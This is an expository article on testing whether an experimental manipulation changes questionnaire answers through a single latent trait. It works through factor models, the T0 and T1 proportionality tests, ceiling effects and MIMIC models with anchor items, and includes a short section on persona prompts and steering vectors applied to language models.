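# Testing whether a manipulation changes questionnaire answers through one latent trait

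## What it means for a manipulation to act through one latent trait

Psychologists study attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion, depression or satisfaction with life. They usually measure them with a questionnaire, a list of statements or questions called *items*. Respondents mark how far they agree with each item, often from 1 to 5, and the researcher adds up the marks. In adding them, the researcher assumes that one unobserved variable, the *latent trait*, causes the answers to all the items. On this view, extraversion leads people to agree with both "I start conversations" and "I feel comfortable around people".

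Experimenters rely on the same assumption when they compare the scores of a treated group and an untreated one. A *manipulation* is whatever the experimenter changes between conditions, such as a drug, a course of coaching or, when the respondent is a language model, an instruction to play a certain character. The manipulated group could score higher on an extraversion scale because the manipulation made its members more extraverted, which is the obvious reading, or because it changed the answers to one or two items without changing the trait.

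A total score can hide large differences between the parts of a trait. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, analysed 552 people who had used a smartphone coach for three months to change one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Of these, 110 had chosen to become more extraverted. The questionnaire splits extraversion into three facets of four items each. Sociability rose by 0.89 standard deviations during the coaching, while assertiveness rose by 0.12 and energy level by 0.20, and neither of these smaller changes was statistically significant. A single extraversion score would blend the three into a moderate rise in extraversion as a whole. Change was also uneven within assertiveness, where agreement with "Has an assertive personality" rose by 0.37 points on the five-point scale while the other three items did not change.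 These figures are weak evidence about what the coaching caused, because participants chose their own goals and the comparison group consisted of people working on other traits, but a total score would hide uneven changes even in a perfect experiment.

### The one-factor model

To say precisely what "through the trait" means, one needs an equation that connects the trait to the answers. The simplest is the one-factor model:

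X_j = intercept_j + loading_j × trait + error_j

X_j is a person's answer to item j. The *intercept* is the expected answer of a person whose trait level is zero. The *loading* is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. With an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, people at trait level zero answer 3 on average, and people one unit higher answer 3.8 on average. The *error* is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word or a memory of last weekend's party. Errors average zero and are unrelated to the trait. In the usual version of the model they are also unrelated to one another, so answers to different items are correlated only because of the trait.

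That last condition lets researchers estimate loadings without observing the trait. If the trait has a variance of 1, the covariance between two items equals the product of their loadings (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020, *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*). Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their covariances are 0.56 (items 1 and 2), 0.48 (items 1 and 3) and 0.42 (items 2 and 3). A researcher who knows only the covariances can multiply 0.56 by 0.48 and divide by 0.42 to get 0.64, the square of the first loading. Two items would not be enough, because many pairs of loadings have the same product.

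The trait has no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe the common choice, which gives the trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, prefer to set one item's loading to 1, which expresses the trait in that item's units. They prefer this because standardised units depend on the sample, so the same effect can look different in two studies. Nothing below depends on this choice. The examples give the trait a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the control condition.

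A straight line only approximates how answers from 1 to 5 depend on the trait, and it doesn't work for yes-or-no answers because it can predict probabilities above 1. Item response theory, the family of models that Chen and colleagues review, also adds an intercept to a loading times the trait, but then passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get the probability of a "yes". The same ideas apply to these models, but the arithmetic is easier with a straight line.

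### Three routes to the same score

Path diagrams show the possible routes from the manipulation to the answers, with each arrow standing for a causal effect of one variable on another. Every diagram here has an arrow from the trait to each item. The diagrams differ in where the arrows from the manipulation end.

In the trait-only diagram, the manipulation has a single arrow, which goes to the trait, so the items change only because the trait changes. In the items-only diagram, the manipulation has arrows to one or more items but none to the trait. In the mixed diagram, it has both kinds. An arrow from the manipulation to an item represents a *direct effect*, or item-specific effect, which is a change in the answer that does not pass through the trait.

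VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that all three diagrams are compatible with the one-factor model, however well it fits. Suppose a manipulation adds one point to everybody's answer on one item. The item's average changes in the manipulated group, but the covariances within the group, which determine the loadings, stay the same. A researcher who fits the model in each group separately will find the same loadings and an equally good fit in both. So the usual evidence that a scale measures one thing, that one factor accounts for the covariances among its items, does not show whether a manipulation acts through that factor. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt complain that researchers routinely confuse the two claims. To separate them, they call the equation the *basic* factor model and reserve *structural* for the stronger claim that outside causes affect the items only through the trait and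 that the items themselves have no effects on anything later. Experiments on questionnaire scores mostly depend on the part about outside causes.

In an invented example used from here on, a scale has five items with loadings from 0.8 down to 0.4, and two manipulations each raise the total score by 1.50 points.

| Item | Loading | Shift under manipulation A | Shift under manipulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
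| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Manipulation A raises the trait by 0.5 and does nothing else, so each item moves by half its loading. Manipulation B moves item 1 a lot and the other items slightly. If item 1 reads "I talk to a lot of different people at parties", B might be a programme that sends people to parties and tells them to talk to strangers.

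A researcher who looks only at the total will treat A and B alike, because dividing 1.50 by the sum of the loadings, 3.0, gives a trait change of 0.5 for both. That figure is correct for A but has no meaning for B, because no single change in the trait produces B's pattern of shifts. The next section turns this into a test on the ratio of shifts to loadings. It is harder to tell whether B belongs to the items-only or the mixed diagram, because the small shifts on items 2 to 5 could come from a small rise in the trait or from four small direct effects. Estimating the two kinds of effect together requires further assumptions.

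The difference matters when the questionnaire changes. Without item 1, A still raises the total by 1.10, while B raises it by 0.40. If we add an item with a loading of 0.6, A should raise the answer to it by 0.30, but we can't predict B's effect without knowing what the item is about. Claiming that people became more extraverted implies something about how they would answer new items and behave outside the questionnaire, and only A supports that claim.

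Such uneven shifts also occur in medicine. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) reports that the effects of these antidepressants differ substantially from item to item. Its simulations indicate that ignoring these differences can produce standard errors as much as 50% too small. If the effect depends on the item, the average effect depends on which items the scale happens to contain, and the usual calculation leaves out this source of uncertainty.

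### Full mediation as conditional independence

When the trait-only diagram is correct, the trait *fully mediates* the effect of the manipulation. There is a way of stating this that needs neither arrows nor a straight line. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, give it in a form they credit to Mellenbergh:

f(answers | trait) = f(answers | trait, condition)

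Here f is a probability distribution, and the bar means "given". In words, once a person's trait level is known, learning whether they were in the manipulated or the control condition does not improve any prediction of their answers.

Without the words "once the trait level is known", the statement would be false for any manipulation that works. Under manipulation A, if the groups are of equal size, somebody who agrees strongly with all five items is more likely than not to come from the manipulated group, because that group has more people high on the trait. The answers therefore give information about the condition, but only through the trait. If one person from each condition is at trait level 0.5, their expected answers are the same on every item, even if the manipulated person started at 0 and the other was always at 0.5.

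Now suppose B is a pure items-only manipulation. If two people, one from each condition, are both at trait level 0, the manipulated one will score 1.10 points higher on item 1 on average. B has a direct effect on item 1 in the sense that this difference remains between people with the same trait level.

Adolf and colleagues illustrate the definition with agreeableness and the wish to make a good impression. If some items invite flattering answers, two equally agreeable people will answer them differently when one cares more about making a good impression, so a difference in scores need not reflect a difference in agreeableness. The second variable can be a characteristic of persons, as in this example, but it can also be the time of measurement, a mood, or an experimental condition.

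The condition covers the entire distribution of answers, so a manipulation that made people answer one item more erratically would violate it even if every average stayed the same. Inferring from the condition that there are no direct arrows takes one more assumption, which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call faithfulness, meaning roughly that effects along different paths do not cancel exactly. Under this assumption, independence given the trait is equivalent to the absence of direct arrows.

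### What random assignment secures

A properly randomised experiment can show that a manipulation changed the answers, but randomisation alone does not show that it did so through one latent trait. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) states the textbook result that, under random assignment, all variables that precede the treatment, including latent ones, have the same distribution in both groups in expectation. Any initial difference between the groups in extraversion, or in the tendency to agree with things, is therefore due to chance. A difference in total scores beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the manipulation, and so is such a difference on any single item. In the example, all ten shifts in the table are causal effects, B's as well as A's.

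Random assignment does not ensure that a treatment changes answers only through the trait, because the errors in the one-factor equation arise after the treatment, when a person reads an item and answers it. For example, coaching that gives people a new association with the word "party" will affect their answers to items about parties, even if the groups were balanced at the start. Fu and Green therefore assume separately that chance decides who receives the treatment and that the treatment is independent of the measurement errors, which they call excludability. An experimenter can guarantee the first assumption by tossing a coin, but the second depends on how the treatment works. Fu and Green warn that standard analyses may be biased when measurement goes wrong in different ways in the two conditions.

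VanderWeele and Vansteelandt show that full mediation constrains the item averages for any variable, randomised or not, even when the associations are confounded. One can therefore look for violations in data like those of Olaru and colleagues, where people picked their own goals. Without randomisation, though, a violation cannot be attributed to the manipulation, because people who sign up to become more extraverted may have read certain items differently all along.

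### Language models as respondents

The same questions arise when a language model fills in the questionnaire. One common manipulation is a *persona prompt*, an instruction that tells the model what kind of person to answer as. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), for instance, the personas combined sociodemographic details with a high, medium or low level of each Big Five trait, and each model filled in a questionnaire and explained its answers.

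A *steering vector* is a direction that the experimenter scales by a chosen strength and adds to a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to change its behaviour. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, derive such vectors from the difference between a model's average activations on 500 statements that express a trait and its average activations on 500 that express the opposite.

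With a language model, random assignment is almost unnecessary, because the experimenter can put the same items to the same model with and without the manipulation. A systematic difference in the answers is then an effect of the manipulation, but it doesn't show whether that effect came through one latent trait. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, ten statements, half of them extraverted and half introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering along an extraversion direction changed how many of the extraverted statements it chose. Like a total score, that count could rise whether the vector favoured a few particular phrases or acted on something common to all ten statements.

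The equation also presupposes that there is a trait for the manipulation to act on, which is usually safe to assume in people but open to doubt in language models. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), earlier work with human personality questionnaires has shown that models answer stably enough to be scored and that the scores differ systematically between models, but has not established whether a score means the same thing in a model as in a person.

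## Checking whether item shifts are proportional to loadings

Manipulation A in the running example moved every item by half its loading. The same regularity holds for any manipulation that acts only through the trait, and the derivation is short. Average the one-factor equation over all the people in one condition. The errors average zero, and under full mediation the intercepts and loadings are the same in both conditions, so

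mean answer to item j = intercept_j + loading_j × mean trait level

Subtract the control condition from the manipulated one. The intercept cancels, which leaves

shift_j = loading_j × change in the mean trait level

and therefore

shift_j / loading_j = change in the mean trait level

Nothing on the right depends on the item, so the ratio must be the same for all of them.

| Item | Loading | Shift ÷ loading under A | Shift ÷ loading under B |
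|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Under A, every item gives the same estimate of the trait change. Under B, the estimated rise from item 1 is almost ten times that from item 2. The other four items also give different estimates from one another, because B moved them all by 0.10 although their loadings differ.

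VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove a more general version as their Theorem 1. For any two items i and j,

loading_i × shift_j = loading_j × shift_i

Multiplying instead of dividing lets the check include an item with a loading of zero, whose shift must also be zero. The shift can be the difference in average answers between any two values of any variable, provided the one-factor equation holds and the variable is independent of the answers given the trait level. Because the proof uses averages, the trait may change by different amounts in different people. The errors of different items may also be correlated. With several traits, each item's shift is the sum of its loadings times the trait changes, and the data can still contradict the model if there are more items than traits. For example, with two traits and five items, two trait changes would have to account for all five shifts.

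Factor analysis programs often report loadings for standardised answers, which have a standard deviation of 1, while experimenters usually report shifts in scale points. Suppose answers to item 1 have a standard deviation of 1.0 and answers to item 5 have one of 0.8. The standardised loadings are then 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing A's raw shifts of 0.40 and 0.20 by these loadings gives 0.50 and 0.40, which looks like a violation of proportionality but arises only because the shifts and loadings are in different units.

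### A test that uses estimated loadings

Even when full mediation holds, the sample ratios will differ by chance. With 200 people per condition and answers that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a shift is 0.10. Dividing by the loading gives the standard error of the ratio, which is 0.125 for item 1 and 0.25 for item 5, so items with lower loadings give noisier ratios. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's statistic T0 tests whether the ratios differ by more than chance would produce.

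To compute T0, the researcher first estimates the loadings from the covariances between items, as in the earlier example with three items. This works only if the errors of different items are unrelated. The T0 procedure also needs positive covariances, so the researcher reverses the scoring of any reverse-keyed item (one that a person high on the trait should disagree with) before estimating the loadings.

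The loadings then predict how much each item shifts for any given change in the trait. A computer finds the trait change and baseline item averages that minimize a weighted sum of squared gaps between the predicted and observed averages. The weights reduce the influence of noisy averages and keep a chance fluctuation shared by several items from being counted several times. T0 is this minimum sum multiplied by the number of respondents. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also adjust the weights to allow for error in the estimated loadings.

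If full mediation and the one-factor model hold, T0 follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Its degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways the data could deviate from the model. With d items and p conditions, there are d(p−1) item shifts relative to the control condition. The model explains them with p−1 trait changes, which leaves (d−1)(p−1) degrees of freedom. For five items and two conditions, that is 4, and T0 exceeds 9.49 by chance only 5% of the time.

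A simplified calculation for the running example treats the loadings as known and assumes that every answer has a standard deviation of 1 within each condition. If 200 people per condition produced exactly the shifts in the table, T0 would be 0 for A and about 139 for B. The single trait change that best fits B is 0.73, which predicts shifts of 0.58, 0.51, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.29. The observed shifts were 1.10 for the first item and 0.10 for each of the other four, so the prediction is far too low for the first item and too high for the rest.

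T0 can also be seen as comparing two estimates of the relative loadings, one from the covariances among the answers and one from the responses to the treatment. Fu and Green point out that a randomised treatment can be used to estimate relative loadings because, if it works only through the trait, the shift on item 2 divided by the shift on item 1 equals loading 2 divided by loading 1. Under A, the shifts give 0.35/0.40 = 0.875, which matches the loadings' 0.7/0.8. Under B, they give 0.09. When the two estimates clearly disagree, at least one assumption is wrong.

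T0 can reject full mediation when a different assumption is wrong. Suppose items 4 and 5 have nearly the same wording, which adds 0.20 to the covariance between them. A researcher who estimates loadings from items 1, 4 and 5 alone will then get a loading of 0.71 for item 4 instead of 0.50. Under manipulation A, item 4's ratio of shift to loading falls from 0.50 to 0.35, although A has no direct effect on any item. With more items the distortion is smaller, but it can still lead T0 to reject full mediation in a large sample.

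### A test that needs no loadings

To avoid this problem, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt propose a second statistic, T1, which makes no use of covariances to find the loadings. It requires at least three conditions. Write the shifts as a table with one row per item and one column for each condition other than the control. Under full mediation, every entry is the item's loading times the trait change in that condition:

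shift of item i in condition z = a_i × b_z

Such a table has *rank one*, meaning that each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, as in a multiplication table. Its columns are therefore multiples of one another. T1 estimates the row and column numbers directly from the average answers and measures the remaining misfit in the same way as T0.

Two conditions are too few because the table then has only one column, and row numbers equal to the shifts fit it perfectly. With d items and p conditions, d(p−1) shifts are fitted with d row numbers and p−1 column numbers. One of these numbers is redundant, because doubling all the row numbers and halving all the column numbers leaves the fitted shifts unchanged. This leaves (d−1)(p−2) degrees of freedom, or 4 with five items and three conditions. T1 can be used even with two items, where loadings can't be estimated from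 covariances.

T1 can miss a manipulation's direct effects on individual items. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt present the rank-one pattern as equivalent to Theorem 1, but their proof that the pattern implies the theorem chooses loadings to fit the shifts. The two are not equivalent if the covariances have already fixed the loadings. For example, suppose a third condition applies manipulation B at half strength and moves the items by 0.55, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. T1 detects no violation because these shifts are exactly half of B's, although item 1 still moves far more than its loading allows. T1 will likewise miss a direct effect that grows in proportion to the trait effect, or a purely item-specific effect at several doses.

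Different manipulations make better conditions for T1 than different doses of one manipulation, such as several strengths of one steering vector. If the third condition is A, the table has the columns (0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20) and (1.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), which are far from proportional.

### Two applications to survey data

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried both statistics on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used questionnaire with five items rated from 1 to 7, using data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. They compared the items against an outcome, whether the respondent died in the four years after answering, rather than a randomised treatment. Theorem 1 covers this case too. If life satisfaction is a single trait and death is related to the answers only through it, the gap between survivors' and non-survivors' earlier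 answers on each item must be proportional to that item's loading.

An earlier analysis of the survey by Kim and colleagues had suggested a problem. People in the top third of the total score had 0.74 times the risk of dying of those in the bottom third, after adjustment for health, income, personality and many other factors. Analyzed separately, four of the five items had risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), so agreement with it was hardly associated with survival.

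With 12,135 respondents, T0 was 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). T1 requires more than two groups, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt formed four by combining death or survival with whether the person had earlier exercised at least once a week. These groups contained 10,362 people, and T1 was 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom, also far larger than expected by chance.

The rejection of a single life-satisfaction trait that accounts for all these associations is therefore robust to correlated errors. It is less clear why the model fails. Both tests left out the background variables that Kim and colleagues had adjusted for. If older people tend to have fewer regrets than equally satisfied younger people, the regret item will not fit the pattern of the others, even if regret has no bearing on survival. That still contradicts the strict claim that everything related to the items works through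 one trait, but it does not show what an intervention on life satisfaction would do. The result also depends on sample size. T0 multiplies the misfit by the number of respondents, so the same averages and covariances in a sample a tenth as large would have given 5.7, which is not significant. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still regard the scale as a useful summary of several aspects of satisfaction, which may or may not include an absence of regret.

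A randomised trial gives more direct evidence about manipulations. Fu and Green reanalysed a door-to-door canvassing experiment with 1,578 respondents. Some people had a conversation about immigrants that included an exchange of personal stories, some had a shorter conversation without the stories, and others were in a comparison group. The outcomes were a five-question index of attitudes and a three-question index of policy views. The full conversation raised the two indices by 0.383 and 0.635, and the short one raised them by 0.231 and 0.364. The effect on policy views was 1.66 times the effect on attitudes for the full conversation and 1.58 times for the short one. These ratios would be equal if the shifts had rank one, and they are close. With two outcomes and three conditions, the test of the latent-trait model has one degree of freedom, and the model fitted well (p = 0.92).

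This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because none of the four effects differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. Adding people's attitudes before the canvassing makes the comparison more informative, because under the model these baseline attitudes should be related to the two outcomes in the same ratio as the treatment effects. The ratio was 1.55 for baseline attitudes and 1.65 for the full conversation, whose effects were now clearly positive, and the model again fitted well (p = 0.98). However, the test uses two indices rather than the eight separate questions, so a direct effect on a single question would go undetected unless it were large enough to shift the whole index.

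### Correlating loadings with shifts

An older procedure, the *method of correlated vectors*, is still tempting because it needs only a correlation between two lists of numbers. Arthur Jensen, an American intelligence researcher, developed it to examine Spearman's hypothesis, the disputed claim that differences between ethnic groups on cognitive tests are due to *g*, the general factor that accounts for the positive correlations among such tests. The researcher correlates the tests' loadings on *g* with the standardised differences between the groups on those tests. Researchers who use the method read a clearly positive correlation as support for the hypothesis.

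In an experiment, the method would correlate item loadings with item shifts. For manipulation A the correlation is 1, as it should be. For manipulation B it is 0.71, which is higher than the 0.63 that Jensen reported as typical for group differences on batteries of tests, even though B's shifts are far from proportional to the loadings. Item 1 happens to have both the highest loading and the largest shift, which is enough to produce a strong correlation.

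Shifts can also correlate perfectly with loadings without being proportional to them. Suppose a manipulation directly raises every answer by 0.30 and also raises the trait by 0.5. The shifts run from 0.70 for item 1 to 0.50 for item 5 and correlate perfectly with the loadings, but the ratios of shift to loading range from 0.88 to 1.25. A correlation of 1 shows only that the points lie on a rising straight line, and proportionality also requires that line to pass through zero.

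The method has worse problems when applied to single items, as Wicherts (2017) shows in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*. He examined studies of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test with 60 items scored right or wrong. These studies replaced loadings with the correlation between each item and the total score, and shifts with the difference between groups in the proportion of correct answers. Both quantities depend on how hard the item is for the people taking it. An item that nearly everybody solves cannot correlate strongly with the total, because its answers hardly vary, but the same item may have the highest correlation of all in a less able group.

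In one of Wicherts's artificial examples, five items measure ability in the same way in every group, and a person solves an item whenever their ability exceeds its difficulty. Even so, the item-total correlations of the lowest-scoring group correlate at −0.72 with those of the highest-scoring group. He then calculated what the method would give for 60 such items and pairs of groups that differed only in the distribution of ability, so the hypothesis was true in every case. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.97, depending on how far apart the groups were and which group supplied the item-total correlations.

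To test whether the method can detect a false hypothesis, Wicherts replaced the reasoning items in one of the two groups with either 60 questions about anxiety and anger or 60 questions about the Big Five personality traits. He reduced the answers to two categories and ordered the items by how often people endorsed them, to imitate the ordering by difficulty in Raven's test. Scores on neither substitute correlated meaningfully with a reasoning test that some of the same people had taken. Comparisons with groups who had taken the real Raven's test still produced average correlations of 0.23 for anxiety and anger and 0.29 for personality, compared with an average of 0.30 in published studies that had used Raven's items in both groups. The method therefore could not distinguish a difference in reasoning ability from a comparison between a reasoning test and an anxiety questionnaire. This happens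 because item-total correlations and group differences both tend to be largest for items that about half the people get right or endorse, whatever the items measure.

The dispute continued when Wicherts repeated the criticism in *Ignoring psychometric problems in the study of group differences*, a comment on a later study. Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek (2018) replied in *Analysing Group Differences in Intelligence Using the Psychometric Meta-Analytic Method* that he was attacking a strawman, because he had ignored a version of the method that pools studies and applies meta-analytic corrections. Wicherts answered in *This (method) is (not) fine* that correcting for sampling error and unreliable measurement cannot repair the method. His artificial examples show this, because they contain none of the sampling error or unreliability that such corrections remove, yet their correlations still ranged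 from almost 0 to almost 1.

This problem should be smaller for five-point answers and proper factor loadings than for right-or-wrong answers and item-total correlations. But Wicherts's explanation suggests that T0 and T1 both face a difficulty because the answer scale is bounded at both ends.

### Ceilings and ordinal answers

An answer can't rise above 5 on a five-point scale. If people already agree strongly with an item before the manipulation, even a large rise in the trait can raise their answers only slightly, so the item will shift less than its loading predicts.

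An invented example illustrates the size of the distortion. Suppose each person has an unrounded response to an item, which depends linearly on the trait, and marks the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Two items both have a loading of 0.8 on the unrounded scale. In the control condition, the unrounded responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 3.0 for one item and 4.5 for the other. After rounding, the average answers are 3.00 and 4.32. Fitting a straight line to the control group's answers gives loadings of 0.77 and 0.56, because rounding at the top of the scale also weakens the relation between the answer and the trait.

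| Rise in the trait | Shift, middle item | Shift, item near the ceiling | Shift ÷ loading, middle item | Shift ÷ loading, item near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 1.80 | 1.11 |

The manipulation has no direct effect on either item in any row of this table. For a rise of half a standard deviation, the ratios still nearly agree because the ceiling reduces the loading about as much as the shift. For a rise of two standard deviations, the middle item implies a trait change 60% larger than the other item does, and T0 would reject full mediation in a sample of moderate size. If the manipulation is so strong that everybody answers 5 to both items, the shifts are 2.00 and 0.68. These are just the distances from each item's original mean to 5, and they contain no information about loadings. Floors have the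 same effect when a manipulation lowers the trait.

An *ordinal model* treats the marks from 1 to 5 as ordered categories instead of quantities. It keeps the unrounded response and estimates the *thresholds* at which people move from one category to the next. In the invented example, a rise of one standard deviation in the trait increases the share of people who answer 5 from 6.7% to 24.2% on the middle item, and from 50.0% to 78.8% on the item near the ceiling. These changes look quite different as percentages, but as positions on a normal curve they run from −1.5 to −0.7 and from 0 to 0.8. Both are shifts of 0.8, the loading times the trait change. Proportionality therefore holds exactly on the unrounded scale. The other thresholds give the same 0.8, so the model also allows a check within a single item. If the share of 5s rises by more than the share of 4s and 5s together implies, the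 manipulation has done something other than push responses upward.

The calculation assumes that unrounded responses follow a normal or other specified distribution and that the manipulation does not move the thresholds. It also needs answers on both sides of a threshold in both conditions. When everyone in a condition answers 5, we can infer from the model that the response rose, but not by how much.

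Fu and Green prefer to address the problem when designing the experiment. They recommend adding up several coarse questions into an index with many possible values and few people at either end. In their simulations, the relation between such an index and the trait becomes closer to linear as the number of yes-or-no questions rises from 5 to 20. An index works well for estimating the effect on the trait but, as in the canvassing trial, it hides the item-by-item pattern that a test of proportionality examines.

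*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* shows why an ordinal model alone is not enough. It covers 24 placebo-controlled trials and the 5,313 patients who had ratings after six weeks, on a 17-item depression scale with three or five categories per item. On the model's logarithmic scale, the drugs lowered the average item by 0.20, and the standard deviation of the effects across items was 0.18, nearly as large. Allowing each item its own thresholds did not change the results, so differences in how people used the categories do not explain the variation.

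However, the model assumes that all 17 items have the same loading, so full mediation implies equal shifts and any variation counts as item-specific. If the loadings differ, a drug that acts only through depression will also move the items by different amounts. Half of the variation came from six items, including depressed mood and feelings of guilt, that earlier researchers had picked out as a one-dimensional measure of severity. These items fell by 0.38 on average and the other eleven by 0.11. Full mediation could account for that gap if the six items had loadings about 3.4 times as high as the rest. That is a large ratio, but it is less implausible for a scale that also has items on weight loss and insomnia.

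The drugs' side effects are better evidence for direct effects. Insomnia, loss of appetite and sexual problems also occur in healthy volunteers who take the drugs, so the drugs evidently don't cause these problems in them through depression. Patients with such side effects also score higher on the corresponding items of the depression scale. Separating these effects from a change in the trait requires a model that estimates both for each item, with at least one *anchor item* that the researcher assumes the drug doesn't affect directly.

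## Estimating trait effects and item-specific effects together with the MIMIC model

When T0 or T1 rejects full mediation, the researcher still doesn't know which items have direct effects or how much the trait changed. The MIMIC model can estimate both. In this "multiple indicators, multiple causes" model, the items are indicators of the trait, and observed variables such as the experimental condition are its causes. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the model to Arnold Zellner and Arthur Goldberger's work in the early 1970s. Goldberger and Karl Jöreskog published the standard treatment in 1975. In the 1980s Bengt Muthén extended the model to yes-or-no answers, so researchers could use it to look for biased test items.

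The model consists of two equations. Let *condition* be 0 for people in the control group and 1 for people in the manipulated group.

trait = β × condition + residual

X_j = intercept_j + loading_j × trait + δ_j × condition + error_j

Here β is the effect of the manipulation on the trait, and the residual stands for the differences between people in the same condition. The new term in the equation for the answers, δ_j, is the direct effect on item j. Residuals and errors average zero, so the mean answer is intercept_j in the control group and intercept_j + loading_j × β + δ_j in the manipulated group. Subtracting gives

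shift_j = loading_j × β + δ_j

If every δ_j is zero, the manipulation's effects follow the proportional pattern that T0 tests. If β is zero, the manipulation has only direct effects. If β and at least one δ_j are nonzero, it has both trait and direct effects.

### Direct effects as differential item functioning

Psychometricians have studied δ_j for decades as *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when members of two groups answer an item differently although they have the same trait level. The groups are often men and women, or speakers of two languages, but *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the methods, also mentions groups that an experimenter creates. For yes-or-no items, δ_j is a difference in log odds. If δ_j is 0.7, a manipulated person has about twice the odds of answering "yes" as a control person at the same trait level.

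These methods also work in experiments, but the usual remedy of rewriting or removing such items does not. Test developers can change the items before the test goes into use. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, point out that a treatment's direct effects can be detected only after people have received it. A researcher who then drops the affected items is choosing the outcome measure after seeing the results, and so has to estimate the trait effect with those items still in the data.

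The MIMIC model gives each item a single loading, so it covers only direct effects that are equally large at every trait level. Wallin and Huang explain that if a manipulation changes how strongly an item depends on the trait, the researcher needs to add a term to the model or estimate separate item parameters for each condition.

### Why the data cannot determine every effect

A scale with five items yields five shifts, but the model has six unknown effects, namely β and the five δ_j. To see what this implies, take any number c, replace β by β + c and replace each δ_j by δ_j − c × loading_j. The shift of item j becomes

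loading_j × (β + c) + δ_j − c × loading_j = loading_j × β + δ_j

which is the shift it had before. The agreement goes beyond averages. In the altered model, every manipulated person has a trait level higher by c, and the altered direct effects take away from each answer exactly what the higher trait adds. Both models therefore predict the same answers for everybody, and neither a larger sample nor a better statistical method can separate them.

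The problem arises even for manipulation A, which moved every item by half its loading. We assumed that it raised the trait by 0.5 and had no direct effects. With c = −0.5, the same data could come from a manipulation that doesn't affect the trait and has direct effects of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 on the items. Most people would find the first account more believable, because the second needs five separate effects that happen to be proportional to the loadings, but both accounts fit the data equally well.

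Chen and colleagues note that, with at least three items and unlimited data, this is the only ambiguity in the model. One more fact, such as the direct effect on one item, is enough to determine everything else.

Two items can be compared without any additional fact. Dividing an item's shift by its loading gives β + δ_j / loading_j, so β cancels when one item's ratio is subtracted from another's. Under manipulation B, which moved item 1 by 1.10 and each of the others by 0.10, the ratios of items 1 and 2 differ by 1.23. The manipulation must therefore directly affect at least one of the two, but the comparison can't show which. Wallin and Huang describe tests based on such pairwise comparisons for items with equal loadings.

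### Choosing anchor items

The traditional solution is to choose one or more anchor items and set their direct effects to zero. If items 2 to 5 are the anchors for manipulation B, their shifts have to come from the trait, and the trait change that fits them best is 0.17, under the same simplifying assumptions as in the calculation for T0. This change accounts for 0.13 of the shift on item 1, which leaves a direct effect of 0.97. If item 1 is the only anchor, all of its shift has to come from the trait, which must have risen by 1.10 / 0.8 = 1.38. That rise should have moved the other items by 0.55 to 0.96, but they moved by only 0.10, so the model has to include a large negative direct effect on each of them.

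| Item | Shift | Anchors 2–5: through the trait | Anchors 2–5: direct effect | Anchor 1: through the trait | Anchor 1: direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.45 |

One researcher will report that the programme made people talk to strangers at parties but hardly changed their extraversion. The other will report that it raised their extraversion a great deal, but that four of the five items did not reflect the rise.

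Fit does not settle the disagreement between the model with four anchors and the model with one. With 200 people per condition, the four-anchor model fits very well, with a misfit of about 0.2 on 3 degrees of freedom, compared with 139 for the model without direct effects. But the one-anchor model fits any data perfectly, because it has as many free effects as there are shifts.

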